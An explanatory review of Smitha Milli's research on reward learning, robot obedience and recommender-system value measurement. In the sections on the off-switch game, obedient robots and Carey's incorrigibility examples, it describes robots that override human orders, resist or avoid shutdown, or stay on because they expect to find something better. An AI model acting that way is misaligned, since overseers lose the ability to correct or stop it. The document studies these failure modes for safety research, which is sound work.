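# Smitha Milli's research on reward learning and recommender systems, 2017 to 2022

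## What is reward learning, and when should a robot disobey an order?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system uses people's behaviour to infer what they want, instead of following an objective written by a programmer. Smitha Milli worked on it at UC Berkeley from 2016 to 2022, and much of that work is about what happens when the system's assumptions about people are wrong.

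Machine learning is good at maximising a number once somebody has supplied the number. In Go, this is easy to supply because the goal is to win the game. Milli's doctoral thesis, *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (2022), gives the harder example of a self-driving car, where the programmer has to decide how much weight to give to distance from other cars, the speed limit and reaching the destination. The programmer is trying to write a *reward function*, a rule that gives each possible behaviour of the machine a number for how good it is for the person served. People who can't write one can still drive, give orders or compare two routes, and all of that is evidence about the reward they have in mind. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is reward learning from observed actions or orders. It involves finding the reward function that would make them sensible.

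"Sensible" has to leave room for mistakes. The usual model is a Boltzmann-rational (or noisily rational) person, who picks option $a$ with probability

$$P(a \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(a;\theta))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta R(a';\theta))}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the unknown parameters of the reward function $R$, and the rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options one point of reward apart, this person gets it right 73% of the time at $\beta=1$ and 99% at $\beta=5$. The machine then updates by Bayes' rule: it multiplies the probability of each candidate $\theta$ by the probability of the observed choice under that $\theta$, and rescales. If the formula doesn't describe the real person, or the true reward isn't among the candidates, the model is *misspecified*.

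Milli came to reward learning as a Berkeley undergraduate. In their PhD thesis, Milli credits Stuart Russell, who told them bluntly in 2016 that AI research was misguided in assuming a correct objective. That year, Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, which aims to develop "provably beneficial" systems that humans can keep under control, according to its 2020 progress report. Milli's paper on obedient robots dates from their undergraduate years, according to CHAI's *Spotlights*, a page of student profiles, and the thesis has no chapter on it. Anca Dragan and Moritz Hardt supervised the PhD. Milli now works at Meta's FAIR laboratory, according to *Smitha Milli*, a short biography from Foresight Institute.

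### The off-switch game

The obedience paper grew out of the simpler problem that a robot maximising a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't pursue that objective while switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked what would give the robot a reason to leave the switch working.

In their game, the robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the human, $U$. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. A rational human allows the action exactly when $U \geq 0$. Waiting is therefore worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$, which is at least as much as the better of the other two options.

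*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example of Russell's in which an assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. The assistant thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking is worth 10 on average. Asking first is worth 18, because Alice says yes 60% of the time and the hotel is then worth 30 on average. If the assistant is more confident that the hotel is worth booking, with a range from −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so asking is only slightly better.

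That matters if the assistant sometimes hears the wrong answer from Alice, as in Neth's case of a noisy channel. In the first version, asking stays worthwhile until about 31% of the answers are wrong. In the second, an error rate of 1.3% is enough to make booking without asking the better choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded more generally that an overconfident robot will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one won't be much use.

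### Orders as evidence

The off-switch game takes the robot's uncertainty as given. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) lets the robot learn, so its uncertainty can shrink. Each available action $a$ has a list of features $\phi(a)$, and its reward is the weighted sum $\theta^T\phi(a)$. The human knows the weights $\theta$, but the robot doesn't. In each round, the human orders an action, and the robot sees the order and then does whatever its own policy selects. New actions become available each round regardless of what the robot did before, so it has nothing to gain from experimenting.

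A blindly obedient robot carries out every order. An IRL robot fits an estimate $\hat\theta$ to all the orders so far and takes the best action under that estimate, even if the human just ordered a different one. *Obedience* is the probability that the robot does what the human ordered. The *autonomy advantage*, $\Delta$, is the expected reward of the robot's action minus the expected reward of the ordered one. The blindly obedient robot has $\Delta=0$, so a robot can only do better than the orders by sometimes disobeying them.

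If the robot's prior and its model of the human are both correct, the best possible robot is the IRL robot that uses the posterior mean, the average of $\theta$ after the Bayesian update. Because reward is linear in $\theta$, the best action for the average $\theta$ also has the highest expected reward. The robot compares the human's order with the other actions and disobeys only when one of them has a higher expected reward given everything it has seen, including the order, so $\Delta \geq 0$ in every round. This guarantee holds only on average, across possible owners and the mistakes they make. An owner whose tastes the prior treats as very unusual could well do worse with this robot than with an obedient one.

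The optimal robot is blindly obedient only when the human is perfectly rational. If every order is the best available action, the only remaining values of $\theta$ are ones under which the latest order is best, so averaging over them can't favour another action. If the human errs, the robot's estimate eventually converges to the true $\theta$, and the robot starts to override bad orders. In the limit, $\Delta$ equals the full difference in reward between a perfect human's orders and this human's orders. The proof requires the probability that $\hat\theta$ *equals* $\theta$ to approach one, which won't happen with continuous weights. But a small error in $\hat\theta$ reduces the reward only slightly, so the conclusion about $\Delta$ still holds. When the human is erratic, the robot has more to gain by overriding orders but also learns more slowly from them.

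### Orders that no reward can justify

Suppose there are three actions, with features [−1,−1], [0,0] and [1,1]. Their rewards are $-(\theta_1+\theta_2)$, 0 and $\theta_1+\theta_2$. The third action is best if the sum is positive and the first is best if it is negative, so the middle one is never the only best action. A noisily rational human will still sometimes order it (about a quarter of the time if $\beta=1$ and the sum is 1). Milli and colleagues conclude that an IRL robot will never obey that order, because it only takes actions that are best under some $\theta$. They call an order *undominated* if some $\theta$ makes it best, which is not true of the middle order.

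If the human's first order is the middle action, the best-fitting estimate has $\theta_1+\theta_2=0$, which makes all three actions tie. The robot's next action then depends on how it breaks ties.

The example is more interesting as an illustration of a bad model. Someone who prefers a room at 20 degrees to one at 10 or 30 will keep ordering the middle temperature, and the order will reflect what they want. If temperature is the robot's only feature, no weight on it can express this preference, so the robot will attribute the orders to human error.

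The posterior mean takes a lot of computation, so Milli and colleagues also studied a robot that needs less. It drops the prior and uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, the $\theta$ under which the orders so far would be most probable. This robot follows the human's first order if any IRL robot would. If some $\theta$ makes the order the best action, multiplying that $\theta$ by larger and larger constants moves the order's probability under the Boltzmann formula towards 1. The probability never reaches 1, so the likelihood has no maximum, and the designer has to cap the size of $\theta$ at some large number. Under the capped estimate, the order has a probability above one half, which makes it the most probable action. In the Boltzmann model, the most probable action is also the one with the highest reward, so the robot obeys. A robot with a prior may disobey the first order, because a strong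 enough prior outweighs a single order.

A wrong $\beta$ doesn't change the maximum-likelihood robot's actions either. The formula contains $\beta$ and $\theta$ only as a product, so a robot that assumes double the true $\beta$ gets half the true-model estimate, and halving every weight doesn't change how it ranks actions. (The cap disturbs this slightly in the early rounds, when it determines the estimate.) A wrong $\beta$ can change the optimal robot's actions, because its prior fixes a scale for $\theta$ and $\beta$ then determines how much weight orders get relative to the prior. The result for the maximum-likelihood robot holds for people who are noisily rational at any level, but not for people with systematic biases, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real humans don't fit the model.

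### Missing features

The simulations use ten actions and ten features, with $\theta$ and all the features drawn from standard normal distributions. The paper's formula divides by $\beta$ instead of multiplying, so its $\beta$ of 2 is equivalent to 0.5 in the formula above. At that setting, a human choosing between two actions whose rewards differ by a typical amount picks the better one about nine times in ten. With the correct features, the maximum-likelihood robot gains an advantage over the obedient one, and its obedience falls over time until it follows only the orders that are optimal.

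Milli and colleagues then gave the robot a model with too many or too few features. Extra features do little harm, since $\Delta$ stays positive and still reaches its maximum. They also make the robot more obedient than it would be with the right model. Missing features are worse because the robot obeys less than it should and $\Delta$ can go negative, which means the owner would be better off with a robot that always obeys.

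Geometry explains much of this. With a single feature, only two of the ten actions can ever be best (the one with the highest value and the one with the lowest), so the robot rejects a first order for any of the other eight. With each extra feature, more of the ten can be best. With nine or more features, all ten are best under some $\theta$.

The same fact lets the robot check whether it is missing features. It obeys for the first ten rounds and works out whether it would have followed each order if that had been the only one it ever received. If it would have followed nearly all of them, it switches to acting on its estimate. Otherwise it stays obedient permanently. (The paper says to expect this to work if "undominated orders are expected to be rare", but it must mean dominated ones.) In the simulations, this robot did better than the plain maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing,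 and equally well when they weren't. But by the count above, the test can't detect a robot that lacks just one of the ten features, because with nine, each possible first order still has some $\theta$ that justifies it.

### Robots that are confidently wrong

The main objection to this approach is that the robot defers only because it is uncertain, and learning removes that uncertainty. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference, and Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as a reply to CHAI from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a rival school of AI safety research. Under Milli's own limit theorem, a robot that has learned enough obeys only the orders it already agrees with. That's fine if what it has learned is true, but a commenter under *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a forum post on the off-switch result,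 imagines an AI convinced that you love vanilla ice cream. If you ask for chocolate, the AI ignores the request because it attributes it to a bias against admitting your plain tastes.

Within months, Carey (2017), with MIRI's support, gave a numerical example of the objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* by adding programmer error to Milli's model. In CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), the framework behind the off-switch game, a human and a robot share a reward that only the human knows. Carey's robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2-52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal odds. The robot has the correct formula 90% of the time. In the other 10%, a programmer has flipped a sign, and the robot computes $2+52\theta$ instead. The faulty robot prefers the risky action whatever $\theta$ is, so neither orders nor learning about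 $\theta$ can change its choice. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and $\theta=1$, the human loses 50. This adds an average loss of 2.5 to a game whose highest possible reward is 2.

Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the robot uses the same faulty formula to make that decision. If the designers hard-wire shutdown instead, the human can order the safe action, shut down any robot that ignores the order, and gain 0.9 on average. This still fails if the robot can find a route that avoids the switch.

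None of this contradicts the theorem that $\Delta \geq 0$, which assumes a correct model. Carey objects that an off switch is meant for cases where the model is wrong. *Should Robots Be Obedient?* also warns that the autonomy advantage can become a "rebellion regret" when the model is wrong, and it treats robots that choose when to obey as a long-term aim. In the meantime, it recommends that designers err on the side of obedience by giving the robot more features than it seems to need, preferring maximum likelihood to the nominally optimal policy, and starting with an obedient trial period.

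Over many rounds, the ten-order test would catch Carey's flipped sign, because under the faulty formula no $\theta$ justifies an order for the safe action, and the test detects orders that can't be justified. It would miss another of Carey's cases, in which the robot can't tell a good action from a bad one, gives both the same label, and always performs the bad one. The robot sees the human repeatedly order "that action", predicts every order perfectly, passes the test, and then does the wrong thing indefinitely. If the good action was shutting down, the robot can't be shut down. Adding features to the reward function doesn't help, because the fault is in how the robot perceives its own actions. Carey's cases show the limits of the paper's safeguards, but they are contrived and can't be used to estimate how often real systems would fail this way.

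A robot can also fail to defer without any programming error. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* extends the off-switch game to 100 rounds, with one action worth −1 and another worth 1. The robot proposes the bad action and the human tells it to shut down. The optimal robot stays on, because it has 99 rounds left to find something better. Giving the human a "wait" button as well as an off switch fixes this. Neth adds that the argument for asking first assumes the robot is certain it will update by Bayes' rule, which is computationally intractable in general. A robot that sees any chance of updating wrongly can sometimes expect to do better by refusing free information.

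*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives a neat recent example. A human and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks, and each has one block left to place. Shape A needs both blocks on the side. Shape B needs one on the side and one on top, in either order. A human who wants A puts a block on the side, but a human who wants B would do that half the time too, so the move at most doubles the odds of A. If the robot initially gives A probability $b$, its updated probability is at most $2b/(1+b)$, however rational it assumes the human is. This is below one half whenever $b$ is below one third, so a robot that begins more than two-thirds sure of B will build B wherever the human puts that block.

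Some authors respond by making deference independent of the robot's reward estimate. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result assumes the AI is already trying to serve the human, which is itself an unsolved problem, and offers a construction that works for any goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a small set of utilities to guarantee deference in a one-round off-switch game where the human and the machine observe different things. Both are closer in spirit to Carey, who wanted a small shutdown module that engineers could verify separately from the rest of the system.

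Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still have the robot learn from people, but they change how it interprets people's moves. Their robot assumes that people choose moves partly to inform it. Under that assumption, someone who wanted B would put the block on top, which is unambiguous, so the robot takes a block on the side to mean A. People can therefore correct the robot whatever it believed at the start. This works only if people do choose their moves that way, and someone who wants B but absent-mindedly puts a block on the side will get A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a more responsive robot leaves people with more control even when its model of them is inaccurate, whereas Milli's work from 2019 had found it more robust to take people literally.

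## How should a machine read behaviour as evidence of what a person wants?

A person showing a robot how to do a task may be *literal*, simply doing the task, or *pedagogic*, doing it in whatever way teaches the robot most. The robot has to assume one or the other, and in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked which assumption is safer when it might be wrong.

In their example, a robot knows that pavement is allowed but not whether grass is. It watches a person walk to a goal that is equally easy to reach on either surface. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either one, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it's allowed. If grass is forbidden, both take the pavement.

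Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot (one that assumes a literal person) gives "grass is allowed" a probability of

$$\frac{\tfrac12\times\tfrac12}{\tfrac12\times\tfrac12+\tfrac12\times 1}=\frac13$$

A pedagogic robot gives it 0, because a teacher would have used the grass if they could.

If the person wasn't teaching, the pedagogic robot has become certain without good reason, and it can't recover. When the same person crosses the grass the next day, the literal robot's probability that grass is allowed jumps to 1. The pedagogic robot's model assigns probability 0 to someone taking the pavement one day and the grass the next, so Bayes' rule gives 0 divided by 0. A literal robot watching a teacher makes a milder mistake. It is too unsure after one walk, but every further walk on the pavement halves the odds that grass is allowed.

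### Which mistake is worse?

Milli and Dragan proved that this asymmetry holds for any task in which the human and the robot share a payoff $U$. Call the literal human and robot $H_0$ and $R_0$, and the pedagogic ones $H_1$ and $R_1$. Each robot is the best possible partner for the human it assumes. The pedagogic human only has to do at least as well as the literal human when working with the literal robot. Then:

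1. $U(H_1,R_1)\geq U(H_1,R_0)$, because $R_1$ is the best partner for $H_1$.
2. $U(H_1,R_0)\geq U(H_0,R_0)$, because teaching doesn't hurt when the robot is literal.
3. $U(H_0,R_0)\geq U(H_0,R_1)$, because $R_0$ is the best partner for $H_0$.

Steps 2 and 3 together show that a literal robot with a pedagogic human does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal human. In the grass example, if the robot has to guess, a literal robot with a pedagogic human is always right, while a pedagogic robot with a literal human is wrong a quarter of the time.

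This comparison changes both the human and the robot, but a designer can choose only the robot. By step 1, the pedagogic robot does at least as well as the literal robot if the human is teaching. So a designer who expects most people to teach can't conclude from the theorem alone that a literal robot is better. The literal robot does have the better worst case, since both robots do worst with a literal human.

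### People who tried to teach

Milli and Dragan studied real people's behaviour using data that Mark Ho and colleagues had published in 2016. Sixty people recruited online moved through small grids towards a goal worth 10 points. The grids had tiles in three colours, and each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible reward functions. Participants knew which colours were safe and earned two cents a point. One group played only for their own points. The other group was told that another person would learn from their path, and that they would get that learner's points as a bonus. People in this teaching group were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles.

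Milli and Dragan gave the paths to both robots and counted how often each identified the correct reward function. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot with the literal group did significantly worse than the literal robot with the teaching group. But with the teaching group, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot, which is the opposite of step 1. That difference wasn't statistically significant, so a cautious reading is that the pedagogic robot's more elaborate model didn't help. Even that is surprising, because the model was a leading one from cognitive science, with settings chosen to match human demonstrations.

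The pedagogic robot did beat the literal one when simulated teachers followed the pedagogic model exactly, so the real teachers must have departed from it. One reason is that some of them weren't really teaching. The pedagogic model was a better fit than the literal model for only 70.0% of the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mix, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one, so the real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways, which Milli and Dragan didn't identify.

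The participants also thought they were teaching a person. People may teach machines differently, so the result doesn't rule out the robot that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose, which relies on people choosing informative moves.

### Better predictions can mean worse inferences

Milli and Dragan tried giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of people, in which a person follows the pedagogic model for some actions and the literal model for others. This mixture predicted the teaching group's behaviour far better than either model alone, but the robot that used it was no better at inferring rewards.

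They explain how this can happen with nine made-up observations of people who have goal A or goal B and do x, y or z. Two models agree about people with goal A (x two-thirds of the time, y one-third) and differ about goal B:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed, goal A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Observed, goal B | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Model 1, goal B | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2, goal B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly and makes the data four times as probable as Model 2 does. But x and z give the goal away under either model, so only the three cases of y test the robot's inference. Under Model 1, y is equally likely for both goals. A robot with an even prior therefore gives the true goal a probability of one half each time, for a total score of 1/8. Under Model 2, y points to B by two to one, and B was the goal in two of the three cases, so the score is 1/3 × 2/3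 × 2/3 = 4/27, which is higher. (The paper prints one factor of 2/3 too many, and with that figure the claim would fail.)

The example works only because the robot's prior is wrong. B was the goal in six of the nine cases, and a robot that started with a two-thirds probability on B would do better with Model 1. But the general point holds even when the prior is right, because a prediction score covers everything people do, including behaviour unrelated to their goal. A model could predict people's walking speed very well and their routes poorly, and the robot can learn about grass only from the routes.

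### One formula for many kinds of behaviour

Walking a path is only one way to reveal a preference. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many others as choices too. For each kind of behaviour, the designer has to specify two things. The *choice set* $\mathcal{C}$ contains the options the person could have chosen, whether or not anybody listed them. The *grounding* $\psi$ translates each option into robot behaviour, which is necessary because a reward function scores what the robot does and can't score a sentence or the press of a button. The probability that a person with reward function $r$ chooses $c$ is then

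$$P(c\mid r,\mathcal{C})=\frac{\exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\right)}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal{C}}\exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\psi(c')}[r(\xi)]\right)}$$

where $\xi$ is a path the robot might take. This is the Boltzmann-rational model again, with an average for options that correspond to more than one path.

| Feedback | Choice set | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two paths on offer | The path itself |
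| Demonstration | Every path the person could have shown | The path itself |
| Correction | Every way of pushing the robot's arm | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Off switch | Press it, or do nothing | Stay put from now on, or carry on as planned |
| Proxy reward | Every reward function the designer could have written | What the robot does with it in training |

The comparison row also gives the usual model for training language models on human preferences, where the two options are two answers to the same prompt.

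The formalism lets a robot treat a press of its off switch as information, even though it looks like only a command. Suppose a robot is about to cross a floor that is equally likely to be lava or harmless. Stopping is worth 0. Continuing is worth −3 if the floor is lava and 1 if it's harmless. With $\beta=1$, a person presses "off" with probability $1/(1+e^{-3})\approx0.95$ if it's lava and $1/(1+e)\approx0.27$ if it's harmless. A press raises the probability of lava from 0.5 to 0.95/(0.95+0.27), or about 0.78. If the person doesn't press the switch, the probability falls to about 0.06. The robot can apply what it learns to other floors that look the same.

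Milli's thesis treats this formula as the literal model, and uses the 2019 results to argue that it is a robust default even when people are teaching. When applied to language, though, the model isn't literal in the everyday sense. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by never moving, but it can infer that the person wants it to go somewhere, because the choice set also includes telling it to stay still, and someone who wanted that could have said so.

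### A written reward function is evidence too

The proxy reward in the last row of the table comes from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017). In the paper's example, a designer named Alice writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target and should prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps with no lava and doesn't think to penalise lava. A robot that maximises her function may drive through the first lava it encounters.

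The alternative is to treat the function Alice wrote as evidence of what she wants. She is likely to write a function if it produces good behaviour *in training*, as judged by her true reward. Since there was no lava in training, her function would have done equally well there whether she hates lava or loves it, so the robot stays as uncertain about her view of lava as it was before. In one approximation, the robot works out what it would do in training with Alice's function, treats that behaviour as if she had demonstrated it $\beta$ times, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

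Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava, because a robot that maximises average reward behaves exactly as if the average weights were certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had it sample reward functions from its posterior and choose the path whose lowest reward across those samples was highest. This robot reliably avoided lava in simple grids. It also did well in a harder version without a lava detector, where each tile was a list of 50 numbers. Every method did much worse when Alice defined her reward on the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

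The same caution makes the robot avoid anything new, even the giant pot of gold in the paper's example. The method also works only if one of its candidate reward functions is close to the true one.

### Which kind of feedback to ask for

One NeurIPS reviewer of *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) compared the best formalisms to a periodic table, which reveals new elements, and objected that the paper revealed no new method. Jeon and colleagues replied with new experiments, and the reviewer then recommended acceptance.

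Because every kind of feedback now has a probability under each reward function, the robot can combine different kinds by multiplying their probabilities, provided the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward. It can also work out which kind of feedback should be most informative to ask for. Jeon and colleagues tested this in eight gridworlds, four for learning and four for testing, and averaged the results over 50 true reward functions. In each of ten rounds, the robot asked for the demonstration or comparison that it expected to rule out the most candidate reward functions. Demonstrations ruled out many candidates at first but few later. Comparisons narrowed the candidates more slowly but ended up more precise. A robot that could use both lost less reward than one with demonstrations alone, and needed fewer questions than one with comparisons alone.

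However, the simulated people never made mistakes, which affects the ordering. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when people are very noisy, even if they are equally noisy at both. Someone giving a demonstration has a huge number of options, and a noisy person often picks one of the many from which the robot would learn little, but a well-chosen comparison leaves those options out.

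When people can give several kinds of feedback, the kind they choose is also evidence of what they want. Jeon and colleagues call this choice *meta-choice*. Suppose a person can either push the robot onto a different path or switch it off. If every path they could push it onto crosses lava, switching it off is the better option, and a robot that considers why they didn't push it becomes more confident that lava is bad. If they push it onto a different path instead of switching it off, the robot learns that reaching the goal matters to them. The model uses the same formula twice, first for the type of feedback and then for the choice within that type. A separate parameter, $\beta_0$, measures how carefully people choose the type.

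The robot gets this extra information by assuming that people choose the type carefully. When simulated people instead picked it at random, the robot's beliefs were badly wrong and it lost a lot of reward. When people took at least moderate care, a wrong value of $\beta_0$ did little harm. Jeon and colleagues advise dropping the assumption for people who seem bad at choosing. The pedagogic robot had the same weakness, since it also learned more from each action by assuming more about the person.

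Effort is another reason to be careful with meta-choice. A second NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that the formalism ignored how much effort feedback takes, and that the easiest kind to give depends on the task: people can more easily demonstrate driving, but more easily judge helicopter flying. Someone might press "off" only because the button is closer than the robot's arm, and a robot that ignores effort would interpret this as a sign of disaster. Jeon and colleagues note that a designer can account for effort both in how the robot chooses its questions and in how it models the person, but their experiments do neither.

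### Options the person never had

A machine usually has to guess which options a person had. In the off-switch example, the robot lowers its probability of lava from 0.5 to 0.06 when the person doesn't object. If the person had left the room and couldn't object, the probability should have stayed at 0.5.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

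In simulated gridworlds, Freedman and colleagues gave a robot the wrong set of options for what a person could have chosen, and measured how much reward it lost compared with a robot that had the right set. If the best option was in both the real and the assumed set, the robot tended to be overconfident when its set was too small and underconfident when it was too large. These errors had tiny effects on reward, which cancelled out on average.

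The average loss was by far the highest, at 2.06, when the person's set lacked the best option and included options the robot didn't know about. It was 0.23 when the robot's set contained all the person's options plus some better ones. Suppose the person has only two terrible paths and picks the one with slightly less lava. If the robot doesn't know about the other path, and every alternative it does know about is shorter and has less lava, it will conclude that the person prefers long paths with more lava.

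Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large choice set, which makes this kind of reversal less likely. But the robot that misread the peanuts already had too large a choice set, so the advice only replaces very bad errors with milder ones. Freedman and colleagues also drew most of their choice sets at random, though people don't overlook options at random.

*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) points out that the choice set for a demonstration may be infinite, which makes the formula hard to apply directly. It instead treats the various kinds of feedback as rankings.

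### How far to trust people's choices

The designer also has to choose $\beta$. If the robot in the off-switch example assumes $\beta=5$, one press makes it 99% confident that there is lava. With $\beta=0.2$, it becomes only 59% confident. Milli's 2017 result that a wrong $\beta$ doesn't affect a maximum-likelihood robot is only partly reassuring here, because doubling $\beta$ for demonstrations alone gives them more weight relative to comparisons.

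Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating $\beta$ is worse than underestimating it. When a person makes a mistake, the probability of that choice under their true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises, so a robot that assumes a high $\beta$ quickly rules out the true reward. If the person makes no mistakes, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones whatever $\beta$ the robot assumes. They advise measuring $\beta$ separately for each kind of feedback by asking people to act on a known reward function, and guessing low if that isn't possible.

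In simulations, a measured $\beta$ also helped with some people who didn't fit the Boltzmann model, such as those who were short-sighted, but not with people who were too optimistic. In a study with seven real users, measuring $\beta$ improved learning from demonstrations, which the experimenters had made difficult with slippery controls. It made little difference to learning from comparisons, which people found easy. The benefit was especially large when the robot chose which kind of feedback to ask for. Seven people is a small sample, and outside an experiment it may be hard to get someone to act on a reward function that isn't their own.

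Later work has kept the formula and made $\beta$ more detailed. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses the formalism to find the environments and feedback that are most informative about the reward. *MAVRL* (2026) learns from simulated preferences, demonstrations and stops, with separate values of $\beta$ for preferences and demonstrations. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), $\beta$ is a list of numbers that reflects how much attention a person pays to each feature of the task. The robot uses one list for the person's first demonstrations and another for the demonstrations they give after it points out features they neglected. The values were tuned on simulated feedback, so how to set them for real people remains open.

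## Can a recommender system measure what users value instead of what they click?

Reward-rational choice allows only for random mistakes, but temptation pushes a person in the same direction every time. In their thesis, Milli gives the example of a dieter who hides Oreos at the back of a cabinet and occasionally gives in and eats them. A robot that assumes the dieter is roughly rational will conclude that they want Oreos, and may try to help by moving the packet to the kitchen table.

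Milli analyses temptation with a model that the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published in 2001. A person first chooses a menu, for example by picking a restaurant, and later chooses an item from it. Each item has a *commitment utility* $c$, which is its worth to someone who can settle on it in advance, and a *temptation utility* $t$, which is its pull in the moment. At the table, the person takes the item with the highest $c+t$. Suppose Ann and Ben are choosing between salad and cake:

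| | Commitment utility | Temptation utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, salad | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Ann, cake | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Ben, salad | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben, cake | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Both order the cake, though Ann would have preferred to commit to salad. Their sums are equal, so no record of what they eat, however long, can tell them apart. Milli proves that this is a general problem. For any record of someone's choices, there is a possible person with the same record and exactly the opposite commitment preferences. (The proof in the thesis has a sign the wrong way round, but the theorem is true once the sign is flipped.)

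Asking people to compare menus before they are tempted solves this, because Ann prefers a restaurant that serves only salad to one that also serves cake, and Ben prefers the one that serves both. In the model, a menu's value is its highest $c+t$ minus its highest $t$, which is 2 for Ann's salad-only restaurant and 0 for the one with cake. Ten items make 1,023 possible menus, but under this formula they have at most 55 different values, so an algorithm can learn the whole ranking from a manageable number of comparisons. The method relies on people foreseeing their own temptation, and Milli didn't test it on real people.

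### Engagement optimisation

Recommender systems have extensive records of what people consume but very few of people choosing between menus of options. Most large platforms rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a paper Milli co-wrote that came out of a workshop for platform employees and academics. For each post, the system predicts how likely the user is to click, like, reply and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results and ranks the posts from highest total to lowest.

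Someone at the company has to choose the weights. When Twitter later published part of its code, the documentation for its main feed listed a like as worth half a retweet, a reply as worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the original author answers as worth 75, according to *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) object that it is hard to tell whether weights like these match what users value. People reply because they are angry, click to find out what something is, and watch addictive videos out of temptation. The right weights also change. For instance, once Twitter's videos began to play automatically, a recorded view was presumably weaker evidence of what a user valued.

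Ranking by engagement keeps people on a platform. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over the next three months. But short-term engagement can be a poor guide even to a platform's own interests. Facebook removed some of the quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users, who viewed about 0.4% more posts after a month but were less active overall after two years. Mark Zuckerberg also wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

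### Value as a hidden variable

Social scientists use *measurement theory* to measure things they can't observe directly, such as quality of life or political ideology. They treat the quantity as a hidden variable, model how it affects things they can observe, and then gather evidence on whether the result measures what it is supposed to.

Milli and colleagues treat value the same way. For each user and item, $V$ is 1 if the user values the item and 0 if not. The system should rank items by $P(V=1 \mid \text{behaviours})$, the probability that the user values the item given everything they did with it. The model is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means the first affects the probability of the second. Arrows run from value to nearly every behaviour, and one runs from clicking to replying because a user can't reply to a tweet without opening it.

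Since nobody observes $V$, a designer can't learn from engagement data alone how $V$ relates to behaviour. The designer has to assume the relation for one behaviour, called the *anchor variable*. For Twitter's notifications, Milli and colleagues chose the "See less often" button and assumed that users never press it on a notification they value, so $P(V=1 \mid \text{See less often})=0$. They rejected the like button as a positive anchor because people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

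An invented example shows how the anchor gives meaning to other behaviour. Suppose users value half of all notifications and press the button on 2% of them. All the presses come from the half they don't value, so the rate there is 4%. If retweeters press the button 0.5% of the time, then

$$P(V=1 \mid \text{retweet}) = 1-\frac{P(\text{press} \mid \text{retweet})}{P(\text{press} \mid V=0)} = 1-\frac{0.5\%}{4\%} = 0.875$$

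Now suppose that 5% of people who click on a notification press the button. The same formula gives $1-5/4=-0.25$, which is impossible for a probability. (If users valued 80% of notifications, the answer would be a possible 0.5, but a click would still count as evidence against value.)

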